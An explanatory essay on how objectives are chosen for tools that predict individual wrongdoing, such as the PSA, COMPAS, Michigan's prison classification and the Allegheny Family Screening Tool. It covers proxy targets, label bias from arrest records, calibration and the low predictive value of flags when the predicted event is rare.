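# Specifying objectives for AI systems that predict individual future wrongdoing

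## What are these systems, and how is an objective given to them?

Courts, prisons, police forces, child-welfare agencies and technology companies use software to estimate how likely a particular person is to do something harmful or unlawful, such as commit a crime, miss a court date or attack a cellmate. The software takes in facts about the person, usually from official records, and produces a number or a category such as "high risk". An official, or a rule that officials wrote earlier, then determines what action follows. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use the term "predictive optimization" for the general practice in which an institution uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and bases a decision about that individual on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 examples, in lending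 and hiring as well as criminal justice. More than 60 percent of the US population lives in places that use risk scores in pretrial decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

The deployer is the institution that adopts such a system and acts on its scores, and the scored person is the person the system makes a prediction about. Somebody has to decide what counts as the bad outcome, what period the prediction covers, how many false alarms are tolerable, and what happens to people with high scores. Together, these choices make up the system's objective.

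Scoring people differs from forecasting where crime will happen. Some police forces have used software such as PredPol, which marked small squares on a city map where crime seemed likely but did not score the people in them. Commanders could then send patrols to those squares. A bad forecast wastes a patrol and exposes everyone nearby to extra police attention, but one identifiable person may spend months in jail because of a bad score. Place forecasts also affect individual scores, because patrols produce arrests and arrests count toward those scores.

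The idea of scoring individuals is about a century old. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his work record and type of offence, and gave a point for each fact associated with success on parole. A table showed how often earlier parolees with similar totals had broken their terms. The federal parole board adopted a similar points score in the 1970s. Prisons also took up the method. Nebraska set up a classification system in the 1970s and later scored inmates with statistical models of future infractions. Hamilton and Kigerl (2016) report that these models routinely put people at too high a level and had an override rate of about 40 percent.

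Machine learning, in which a program finds useful combinations of facts in thousands of past cases, reached this field in the late 2000s, when Philadelphia's probation department began using it to sort its caseload. Duwe (2020), in *The Development and Validation of a Classification System*, described a system that updates its predictions of severe and frequent prison misconduct every six months without a human scorer. In June 2024, Minnesota began using a fully automated tool to predict misconduct, according to *Advancing the Prediction of Prison Misconduct* (2025). But many current tools are still sums that a clerk could do on paper.

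### One case, from arrest to decision

In an invented example, police in New Jersey have arrested a 22-year-old man for breaking into a closed shop at night while unarmed. He has an open charge from an earlier arrest, one misdemeanor conviction, and a missed court date from last year. A judge must decide whether to release him until his trial. In 2017 the state all but abolished cash bail. It also required judges to consider a risk score but left the final decision to them, as Liu and colleagues recount.

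New Jersey's legislature made the first choice about the objective. *Statewide Pretrial Services Program; risk assessment instrument* (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2022) requires the tool to address the risk that a defendant fails to appear in court and "the danger to the community while on pretrial release". Each of these is a construct, meaning the thing the deployer wants to know. Since 2021, the legislature has also barred the tool from counting certain marijuana charges against a defendant. It left the administrative director of the courts to approve a particular tool. New Jersey uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a private philanthropy, developed in 2013.

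Courts don't record "danger to the community", so the developers had to pick something they could count. They chose "new criminal activity", which Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) defines as an arrest, during release and before the current case ends, for any criminal or traffic offence that could carry jail or prison. This is the target variable, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. It serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the construct, which here is danger to the community. The choice of target includes a time window. Here the window lasts until the case ends, so a released defendant who waits eighteen months for trial has three times as long to be arrested as one who waits six.

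Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the national initiative that supports the PSA's users, now labels the outcome "new criminal arrest" in *How the PSA Works*, which is the more exact name. APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) still equates the proxy with the construct: it follows the goal of maximising community well-being and safety with "i.e., minimize the likelihood of a person's rearrest" in brackets.

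Each state also sets its own list of crimes that count as violent, and officials disagree about what belongs on it. In the *AG letter asking for bail reform changes*, New Jersey's attorney general asked the courts to add certain firearms offences and eluding the police to the list, and to have those charges trigger an automatic recommendation against release, whatever the defendant's scores.

After choosing the outcomes to predict, the developers looked for facts associated with them in past cases. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) reports that they had 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, while *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* reports that the formula was based on about 750,000. The prediction a New Jersey judge sees for this man is therefore based on what happened to other people, mostly in other places.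 The developers kept nine factors, covering age, the current charge and criminal history, and left out race, ethnicity and geography.

For risk of new criminal activity, he gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the open charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed court date, for a total of 7 out of 13. For risk of failure to appear, he gets 4 out of 7. The PSA converts these totals to 5 and 4 on its scales of one to six. A third total, for violence, produces only a yes-or-no flag, and he is not flagged.

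New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) supplies the grid that turns the scores into a recommendation. The defendant's square calls for release, with a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week. A 6 on either scale would have meant a preliminary recommendation of no release. The 6 is a threshold, the score at which the deployer starts to act differently. One earlier jail sentence of two weeks would have added 2 points and taken him there. If the police had found an unlicensed handgun on him, the recommendation would have been no release whatever his scores, because of a law on burglary together with a firearms charge that the courts put into effect with New Jersey Courts' *Directive #08-22* (2022). New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes* records that in May 2017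 the state Supreme Court had already approved automatic "no release" recommendations for 13 weapons offences and for people with charges pending from two prior releases.

The tool's own backers object to using it this way. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* says that local policymakers and community members should draw up the grid from "their shared values and priorities", that no grid should recommend detention, and that a serious charge should not automatically move anyone up a level. It also advises against colouring any square orange or red, because the colours "can needlessly raise concerns among decision makers". New Jersey's framework includes detention recommendations, automatic increases and those colours. APPR and New Jersey use the same nine factors and the same points, but APPR treats a high score as a sign that someone needs help getting to court, while New Jersey can treat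 it as a reason to keep them in jail.

The judge decides last and may depart from the recommendation. The prosecutor may ask for detention in any legally eligible case, whatever the recommendation.

### Other tools, other hands

For COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a company made more of these choices, and made them privately. R Street (2023) notes that the developer, Northpointe, now called Equivant, treats the specific factors as proprietary. The usual target is a new offence within two years. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) applied that window to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and set off a long dispute over whether the score is fair to Black defendants. Broward officials used the scores in setting bond. In nine states, judges received scores of this general type at sentencing, and parole boards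 ask much the same question when deciding whether to release someone from prison. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* examines the tool in a New Mexico jail, where the concern is misconduct inside the jail.

Prisons use scores to decide where to house people. On 1 December 2026 the Michigan Department of Corrections began piloting a new classification system, which it developed with the technology nonprofit Recidiviz, at selected men's prisons. The department holds about 32,000 people at four security levels. A prisoner's level determines how freely they can move, how closely staff supervise them and whether they can get vocational training or higher education. The department expects the new system to predict future violence about 30 percent more accurately, according to WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*.

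Nobody outside can tell what the 30 percent refers to. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) pointed out that the department had not explained how it calculated the figure, which facts go into the assessment, whether staff can override it or what safeguards exist against bias. The role of AI is also unclear, since Recidiviz advertises AI in its wider platform but the state's announcement does not use the term for this tool. A 30 percent gain might mean fewer prisoners wrongly sent to high security, more future attackers identified or a better score on a statistical measure of ranking, and the difference matters to prisoners. Within a week of the pilot's start, Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) reported the figure as a goal of cutting the risk of violence by 30 percent. That is a different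 objective from improving predictions, because better predictions reduce assaults only if moving people between security levels does.

In a newer use, outside courts and prisons, companies that run chatbots screen conversations for signs that a user means to hurt someone. OpenAI refers some users to the police. Few users ever carry out an attack, and the company may never hear of those who do, so a screening model probably has to learn from reviewers' judgements of past messages. The closest case in Wang and colleagues' table of eight prominent systems is Facebook's suicide screening. Its construct is suicide risk, and its decision is whether to send a welfare check. Its target variable is whether someone assessed the user as high risk, so the model learns to predict the assessors' judgements.

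### Counting the errors

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 defendants and flags everyone above a threshold, but the court releases all 1,000 anyway, so every outcome becomes known.

| | New arrest before trial | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 620 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of the group in which the predicted event occurs, is 200 in 1,000, or 20 percent. The 180 people whom the tool flagged but who had no new arrest are false positives. They make up 22.5 percent of the 800 people with no new arrest, which is the false positive rate. The 80 people whom the tool did not flag but who had a new arrest are false negatives, 40 percent of the 200. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people for whom the predicted event occurs. Here it is 120 out of 300, or 40 percent. For COMPAS in Broward County,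 Angwin and colleagues put it at 61 percent for any new crime and 20 percent for violent crime.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to any of this. The tool in the table classifies 740 people correctly, fewer than the 800 that a tool would classify correctly by flagging nobody.

Base rates vary widely from one use to another. CBS News (2026) reported 355 assaults on Michigan prison employees in 2025 and 527 on prisoners. If each assault had one attacker and nobody attacked twice, fewer than 3% of the state's prisoners committed a recorded assault that year.

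Calibration concerns the risk figures themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. A tool is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a risk of 30 percent, about 30 percent have the outcome. If 200 of 1,000 defendants have the outcome, a tool that gives all 1,000 a risk of 20 percent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the judge distinguish between them. A tool that is calibrated in one place also may not be calibrated in another. In the places where researchers developed the PSA, about 90 percent of people with a score of 1 were successful, but APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* warns new users that their own rates are unknown until they have collected local data. Wang and colleagues cite places where the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of that in the PSA's training data.

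### Whose interests are at stake

Different people weigh the cells of the table differently. A deployer such as a court or prison department wants defendants to turn up and staff to go home unhurt, and it has a budget and a reputation to protect. A false negative can end up in the newspapers, whereas a false positive is hard to detect if the person is locked up. The scored person wants liberty, a correct file and some way to challenge it. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, a Michigan advocacy group, told the Daily Press about a man who missed parole because the prison had classed him as a gang member. A re-evaluation found that he had left the gang years before, and he was then able to join a programme and go home. The public wants fewer crimes, but it also pays for the prisons and includes the families of the people held in them.

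A person can belong to more than one of these groups. A defendant may live on the street where the next burglary happens. Corrections officers work for the deployer and are also among the likely victims. The prisoners whom Michigan now scores are likely victims too, and they suffered more of the recorded assaults in 2025 than staff did. A prisoner there has reason to fear both a score that is too high for himself and a score that is too low for someone housed near him.

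## What does a risk score actually predict?

The New Jersey burglary suspect's score of 5 out of 6 estimates how likely police are to arrest him again, but a judge who sees it wants to know whether he will commit another crime if released. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police sometimes arrest people who have committed no crime.

If we leave wrongful arrests aside, a person's risk of arrest is the product of two quantities:

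chance of arrest = chance of offending × chance of arrest given an offence

Suppose Alan and Ben each have a 20 percent chance of committing an offence in the next two years. An offence leads to an arrest 25 percent of the time where Alan lives and 50 percent of the time where Ben lives. Alan's chance of being arrested for an offence is then 5 percent, and Ben's is 10 percent. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would rate Ben as twice the risk, and a court with a threshold of 8 percent would act against Ben but not Alan. The tool would also be calibrated, and adding more arrest records would not change either estimate.

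This is label bias, a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the real one. If a quarter of everyone's offences led to arrest, every recorded risk would be too low by the same factor, but the tool would still rank people correctly. The ranking goes wrong when the chance of arrest given an offence depends on where people live, who they are or which crimes they commit. Wrongful arrests probably add to the problem in heavily policed places, because even people who will commit no offence have some chance of being arrested there.

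### How closely arrests follow offending

Arrest data measure some crimes much more accurately than others. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 1*, part of a report by a coalition of technology companies and civil-society groups, contrasts bank robbery with marijuana possession. Banks report nearly every robbery and police take the reports seriously, so police figures are close to the true number. Marijuana possession has no victim to report it, so arrests depend heavily on where officers go and whom they search. Black and white Americans use marijuana at similar rates, yet police are much more likely to arrest Black Americans for possessing it.

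For this reason, many researchers prefer to test risk tools against arrests for violent crime, and they have a reasonable case. In the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a sample of US households about crimes against them, the racial mix of the attackers victims describe roughly matches that of people arrested for violence. Police also have less discretion about whether to arrest someone for a violent crime. Several earlier studies found that police were, if anything, less likely to make an arrest when the offender was Black.

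*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined this case using police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. The researchers kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each of whom the police had listed as Black or White. The records describe the offender even where police made no arrest, so the researchers could calculate how often each kind of offence led to an arrest.

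| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

The gap is in the opposite direction from the marijuana gap. All else equal, a tool trained on these arrests would underestimate violence by Black people relative to violence by White people.

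Much of the gap comes from geography. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5 percent of those with White offenders, so statewide arrest rates differ widely by race. If a single tool covered both cities, a Memphis resident of either race would have about half the recorded risk of an equally violent person in Nashville.

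Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places where more of the offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into solving less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. When the researchers controlled for the circumstances of each incident, the link between the offender's race and arrest grew, shrank or changed sign depending on which incidents they included, so they warn against quoting any single figure for the effect of race. Some police agencies may also not submit incidents that ended without an arrest, which could account for some of the variation between places. The study covers only crimes that police knew about, and victims reported about two in five violent crimes in 2019.

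The defence of violent arrests as a measure is right about national averages, but a risk tool scores individuals, and the averages hide local differences as large as the one between Memphis and Nashville. These differences also affect the tool's inputs, because past arrests undercount past offences, especially for people who lived where police made few arrests.

Few researchers have tried to measure how much bias arrest records introduce into risk scores. *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (Neil and Zanger-Tishler, 2024) reviews the research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime and finds that most tests of algorithmic bias in effect treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending, so a tool can pass a fairness test that uses the same faulty arrest labels as the tool.

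Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues made one attempt in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023). They calculated scores for 10,000 people in arrest records from Harris County, Texas, on the PSA's two arrest scales, a Virginia pretrial tool and a British reconviction scale. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than White people of the same sex, similar age and similar arrest record. The researchers then reversed the formula above, dividing arrests by arrest rates estimated from national surveys to estimate how many offences each group had committed. They assigned the offences that had not led to arrest to people in the sample as simulated offences. Among people with similar totals of real and simulated offences, the gap widened to between 4.5 and 11 points.

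That larger gap depends on survey answers and on how the researchers distributed the simulated crimes, so it only indicates how big the problem could be. It is also in the opposite direction from the gap in the violent-crime study. The Harris County work included drug offences and drink-driving, and among men who admitted those offences in a survey, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than White men to report an arrest. Label bias can therefore raise a group's scores for one kind of crime and lower them for another.

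*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) relies on less direct evidence. In the COMPAS data, it finds a gap of 12 to 19 percent in recorded recidivism between Black and white people who are otherwise similar. Another study found a gap of about 11 percent in pretrial detention, and the paper calls the resemblance a strong indication, though not conclusive proof, that biased arrests cause the recidivism gap. This inference looks weak because two percentages about different decisions can be close for unrelated reasons, and "otherwise similar" covers only the facts in the data.

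All of these studies are limited because nobody has a direct measure of offending. Surveys of victims and offenders come closest, but they describe groups, and a tool needs outcomes for individuals. Partnership on AI suggests using surveys to reweight arrest data, but adds that developers would also need an accepted way to tell whether the reweighting had worked. Mayson is more doubtful about such repairs. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, she argues that without actual offending rates, adjusting the data or the algorithm to fit a preferred picture of offending only distorts the prediction further.

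### When more information makes a prediction worse

Giving a model an extra fact about a person can do harm when the outcome it predicts is a proxy, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Developers often assume otherwise, because they expect the model to use the fact if it helps to predict the outcome and to give it little weight if it doesn't.

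In another version of the Alan and Ben example, each has two arrests over the past two years, and the average person in both neighbourhoods commits six minor offences in that time. Half of offences lead to arrest where Ben lives, so his two arrests suggest about four offences. Only a quarter do where Alan lives, so his two arrests suggest about eight. People with unusually high or low totals tend to move back toward the average, so we assume that Ben will commit five offences over the next two years and Alan seven. At the same arrest rates, Ben can expect 2.5 arrests and Alan 1.75.

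A model that includes neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for Ben than for Alan. But Alan offends more, so the model ranks the two men in the wrong order as an estimate of offending. A model without neighbourhood gives them the same score because their records are otherwise identical. This is also wrong, but less wrong than ranking Ben above Alan.

The general result depends on how a new fact correlates with arrest and with offending among people who are alike on everything already in the model. If the two correlations have opposite signs, leaving the fact out gives better estimates of offending. This happens in the example, where living in a heavily policed area goes with more future arrests but fewer future offences.

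The mathematics is short. Adding a fact changes the mean squared error, measured against true offending, by

V − 2C

Here V, which can't be negative, is the extra variation that the fact adds to the predictions among people who otherwise look the same. C is the average covariance between the predictions and true offending among those same people. If C is zero or negative, the error cannot fall, and it rises whenever the new fact changes any predictions. A positive C reduces the error only if it is more than half of V, so matching signs don't guarantee that a fact is worth including. The simple rule about signs also requires the prediction to be a linear function of the new fact. If arrests differed from offending only by random noise unrelated to anything in the model, more information would generally help, as developers assume.

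A developer can use the data to calculate how a feature correlates with arrest, but must assume how it correlates with offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony cases from a large US county and trained two models to predict re-arrest. One used age and number of past arrests, and the other added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody had recorded who reoffended, they simulated reoffending many times, varying the assumed link between district and offending. The model without the district predicted reoffending better when people from heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and arrest record, and the model with the district did better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Which model the county should use therefore depends on an assumption about offending that can't be checked with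 arrest data.

In health care, researchers could observe something much closer to the real outcome. Some US health systems use software to predict patients' future medical costs, as a proxy for how ill they will be, and choose patients for extra care based on those predictions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one cost model on 150 facts about each patient and another on 128, with past costs and demographics left out of the second. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. However many places the programme had, the smaller model identified more of these patients, and it also selected more Black patients. The researchers used a synthetic copy of the patient data, built to preserve the patterns in the original.

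This result may support the decision by the PSA's developers to leave geography out. But leaving it out doesn't remove geography's effect on the arrest record, which is why Alan still gets too low a score. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) argue that developers can do better by keeping neighbourhood in the model and explicitly modelling how offences lead to arrests. In the same simulated world of crime and policing, this approach beat the model without neighbourhood. However, it needs good prior knowledge of some quantities, such as how strongly neighbourhood affects offending. Where that knowledge is limited, the method can still show how much the predictions change under different assumptions.

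### Does COMPAS predict more than youth?

Another way to examine a score is to check whether it predicts its target better than it predicts something it is not supposed to measure. Psychologists call this property discriminant validity. A depression questionnaire, for example, should predict depression better than it predicts anxiety. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turned this idea into a statistical test and applied it to COMPAS. Earlier researchers had found that age and prior offences alone predict re-arrest about as well as more complicated models, so a COMPAS score might mostly identify young defendants.

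Coston used the Broward County data to test whether the ten-point COMPAS score predicts re-arrest within two years better than it predicts whether a person is under 25. After rescaling the score to fit each outcome, Coston compared each person's errors on the two predictions and found no evidence that the errors for re-arrest were smaller (p ≈ 1). The score also ranks people about equally well on both outcomes. If you pick one person who was re-arrested and one who was not, COMPAS gives the re-arrested person the higher score about 70 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for giving the higher score to the younger of two people on either side of 25.

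Coston also ran the test with race in place of age. The p-value was 0.0255, just above the cut-off of 0.025, so the test did not establish that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts whether someone is Black.

Neither result shows that COMPAS is invalid. Coston treats failure as inconclusive because a good tool can also fail a test designed to be hard for bad tools to pass. The comparison is also flawed, because far fewer people in the data were under 25 than had a new arrest, and average errors tend to be smaller for rarer outcomes even when a score is useless. If 20 percent of people have an outcome, giving everyone a risk of 20 percent produces a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for giving everyone a risk of 50 percent when half of them have the outcome. Rescaling the scores doesn't remove this advantage, which probably explains much of the result for age.

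The closeness of 70 and 69 percent is harder to dismiss, because base rates don't affect that measure in the same way. But young people are arrested more often, so any decent predictor of arrest will also pick out the young to some extent. If COMPAS had passed, it would only have shown that the score predicts arrest better than it predicts youth. We would be just as unsure whether arrest is a good stand-in for crime.

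### Missed court dates and minor offences

Courts know fairly well who failed to turn up, so missed court dates have less of a measurement problem than arrests do. But the record usually doesn't include the reason. When the New Jersey suspect missed his date last year, he may have been hiding from the court, or his bus may not have come.

Partnership on AI notes that people with children to look after or no reliable transport can have innocent reasons for missing court. A tool that groups them with people who run away will give them high scores, and a judge who reads the score as a risk of flight may jail someone who needed a lift or a text reminder. Better targets would require courts to record why people were absent, but developers have found neither consistent data nor agreed definitions for separating wilful flight from other absences.

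Whether this counts as misspecification, meaning that the stated objective differs from the goal behind it, depends on how the court uses the score. New Jersey's statute names failure to appear as a concern in its own right, and it is the right target for a court that wants to know how many hearings will go ahead. The same score is a poor proxy when the court uses it to find fugitives. The Appeal, a criminal-justice news site, notes that officials sometimes use tools built to predict whether people will return to court as if they predicted reoffending.

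A target can also go wrong by combining events that a deployer would treat very differently, as the PSA does when it counts some traffic arrests alongside arrests for violence. *Predicting Arrests, but Little Else*, from the Baker Institute, a think tank at Rice University in Texas, gives drug possession and prostitution as examples. People often repeat both, so someone with one arrest is quite likely to have another, while someone who committed a serious assault in unusual circumstances may never do so again. A tool that predicts "any arrest" could correctly give the drug user the higher score, but a judge who took that score as a measure of danger would worry about the wrong person. Drug possession is a big share of the courts' work, making up 34 percent of felony cases in Texas in 2018. Some tools widen the target further by counting violations of supervision, such as a failed drug test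 or a missed meeting with a probation officer.

Developers can narrow the target, as with the PSA's separate flag for violence. But "violent arrest" still combines several offences, and it gives unintended extra weight to those that more often lead to arrest. In the 16-state data, about a quarter of rapes led to an arrest, compared with more than half of aggravated assaults. Fogliato and colleagues warn that a tool trained on the combined outcome could therefore understate the risk from sex offenders. Developers could instead predict each crime separately, as some already do for violence between partners, but they would have fewer cases to train on.

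### Predicting the agency's own decision

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the outcome being predicted depends on the county's own actions. When someone reports suspected child neglect, a county call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which combines child-welfare, jail, juvenile probation and other county records into a score from 1 to 20. The tool doesn't cover reports of physical abuse or severe neglect, because state law requires the county to investigate them.

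Allegheny County wants to know which children are in danger, but its screening tool predicts which children will go into foster care or another placement outside the home within two years. Sources describe this outcome differently. The county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) refers more exactly to safety problems so significant that a judge will order the child's removal. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group that has criticised the tool, describes the same outcome as the county taking the child away.

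The formula for arrests applies here, with the county agency in place of the police. A child's chance of placement depends on the chance of serious maltreatment and on the chance that the county finds it and acts. A child can also be placed when the danger was slight. If caseworkers are quicker to seek removal from some kinds of families, those families will have higher recorded risk, and the county may mistake its own habits for facts about parents. A judge has to approve the removal, which provides some check, but the judge sees only the cases the county brings.

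The developers had already rejected one target for similar reasons. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the first version contained two models. One predicted placement, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again after the county had declined to investigate. Screeners saw whichever score was higher. But repeat reports could come from parents in a custody dispute, and Black children were more overrepresented in new reports than at any other stage. Screeners also found that cases with high scores on the repeat-report model often didn't seem to need investigating. When the developers compared the scores with hospital records, that model added nothing to the placement model. They dropped it from the second version, which replaced the original in late 2018 and predicted only placement.

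They acknowledged that true rates of maltreatment are very hard or impossible to determine, and that a model trained on placements might be predicting how the system responds instead of the underlying danger. To check, they linked the county's referrals to records from the hospital that most local children use. After a referral that the tool rated as high risk, a child's odds of a hospital visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times the odds after other referrals. The ratio was 1.73 for injuries of any kind and 1.71 for suicide-related visits. These data come from outside the child-welfare system and are the best evidence that the score reflects something about children's safety as well as the county's behaviour.

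The developers also included cancer as a placebo, because neglect shouldn't cause it. Across all children, the ratio for cancer was 1.23, which was not statistically significant, and Vaithianathan and colleagues concluded that the tool was picking out only abuse-related injuries. Their separate figures for Black and non-Black children support that conclusion less well.

| Hospital visit after a high-risk referral | Odds ratio, Black children | Odds ratio, non-Black children |
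|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (placebo) | 0.90 | 1.68 |

For non-Black children, a high score had a statistically significant association with cancer, slightly stronger than its association with abusive injury. The cancer result might be due to chance, since childhood cancer is rare. If it isn't, something besides maltreatment links high scores to hospital visits in this group, and it could also explain some of the association with injuries. For Black children, the score had no clear association with cancer, as expected for a placebo outcome, but its association with abusive injury was weaker. A high score is therefore less predictive of later injuries for a Black child than for a non-Black child, even though the county responds to the score in the same way.

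Under the 2019 rules, a score above 17 for a family with a child aged 16 or under marked the case for investigation unless a supervisor overrode it in writing. This rule applied to 24 percent of all referrals.

The county can point to better results on race. Summarising outside evaluations, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that three studies, including a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, all found smaller racial gaps. One of the Allegheny studies found that the tool eliminated 32 percent of the gap in investigations and the entire gap in removals within six months. These figures describe what the county did to families. A county could remove Black and white children at equal rates and still remove the wrong children. To find that out, it would need a measure of harm that does not come from its own decisions.

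## How reliable is a prediction about one person when the wrong is rare?

Even if court records showed exactly who commits crimes, most of the people a tool flags could be false positives. How far a deployer can trust a flag depends on both how good the tool is and how common the predicted event is.

The share of future offenders that a tool flags is its sensitivity, and the share of everyone else that it clears is its specificity. Suppose both are 70 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, then gives the positive predictive value:

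PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top line is the share of the population who get a flag and go on to offend. The bottom line adds the people who get a flag and don't. At a base rate of 20 percent, the sum is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 37 percent. For a population of 100,000, the results at three base rates are:

| Base rate | Future offenders | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
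|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 14,000 | 24,000 | 37% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,400 | 29,400 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.7 | 30,000 | 0.002% |

The tool performs equally well in every row. A flag always multiplies the odds of offending by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so a flagged person is still very unlikely to offend when offending is rare. In the bottom row, a deployer would have to act against about 43,000 flagged people to reach one future offender. The kinds of attack that lead OpenAI to refer chatbot users to the police are probably closer in frequency to the bottom row than to the top one.

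Catching more of the future offenders barely improves the reliability of a prediction when the wrong is rare. At a base rate of 2 percent, a tool that flagged every future offender but cleared 70 percent of everyone else would be right about 6.4 percent of the people it flagged. For a tool that catches 70 percent of future offenders to be right about half the people it flags, its false positive rate would have to fall from 30 percent to 1.4 percent. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that rate would have to fall to seven in a million.

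Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. The tool in the table fails this standard at all three base rates, because flagging nobody would be right more often. But the standard treats a missed offender and a false alarm as equally bad, which few deployers do.

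Michigan redesigned its prison classification system in response to rising violence. According to state figures reported by Cartwright, assaults on US prison staff rose 77 percent between 2019 and 2024, and assaults between prisoners rose 54 percent. If about 3 percent of Michigan's prisoners attack someone in a year, and the old system had the sensitivity and specificity in our example, only about 7 percent of the prisoners it flagged would attack someone that year. The state expects a 30 percent improvement from the redesign. Whether that means catching more attackers or raising fewer false alarms, more than nine in ten of the flagged prisoners would still attack nobody that year.

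Latessa, a criminologist who helped develop the Ohio Risk Assessment System, thinks judges often misread scores in this respect. He explains in the University of Cincinnati's *Law.com* (2020) that the tools predict the behaviour of a group, so a low score means only that few people in the defendant's group fail. The choice of group is also partly arbitrary. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that developers can often build many equally accurate models that make different predictions about the same person. A man near the threshold may go to jail because the developer happened to pick one of these models.

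### How well tools predict violence

For years the standard reference was a 2012 meta-analysis by Seena Fazel and colleagues, which covered 73 samples and 24,827 people. About 24 percent of them offended over an average of just over four years. Among people whom violence tools rated as moderate or high risk, a median of 41 percent went on to offend violently. The figure was 52 percent for tools that predicted any offence and 23 percent for tools that predicted sexual offences, according to National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*.

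A newer review, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), found similar results in 50 studies of people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. It used the AUC (area under the curve), the same comparison of pairs that produced the 70 percent figure for COMPAS on re-arrest. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For the four tools with enough good evidence on violent reoffending, the average AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a hospital can't use it alone to estimate how many of its flagged patients will be violent. Only nine of the 50 studies reported measures such as positive predictive value, which ranged from 30 to 74 percent for violence, and only one checked calibration. The reviewers rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias.

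*Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (Sivak, Forsman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better recent tests, a Swedish study that checked a tool called FoVOx on 767 patients who left forensic psychiatric care between 2014 and 2023. The tool's AUC was 0.77 in the data used to build it and about 0.70 in the new patients.

When the researchers flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 5 percent, they flagged 90 percent of the patients who offended violently within two years and 65 percent of those who did not. When they raised the threshold to 20 percent, they flagged only 7 percent of the patients who did not offend violently, but missed 78 percent of those who did. Most patients had low scores, so a substantial share of the violence came from the low-scoring groups, even though each person in them was unlikely to offend. An updated version of the tool reached 0.77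 again, but the researchers tested it on the same patients whose records they had used to build it. Correcting for that advantage lowered a closely related measure from 0.75 to 0.72.

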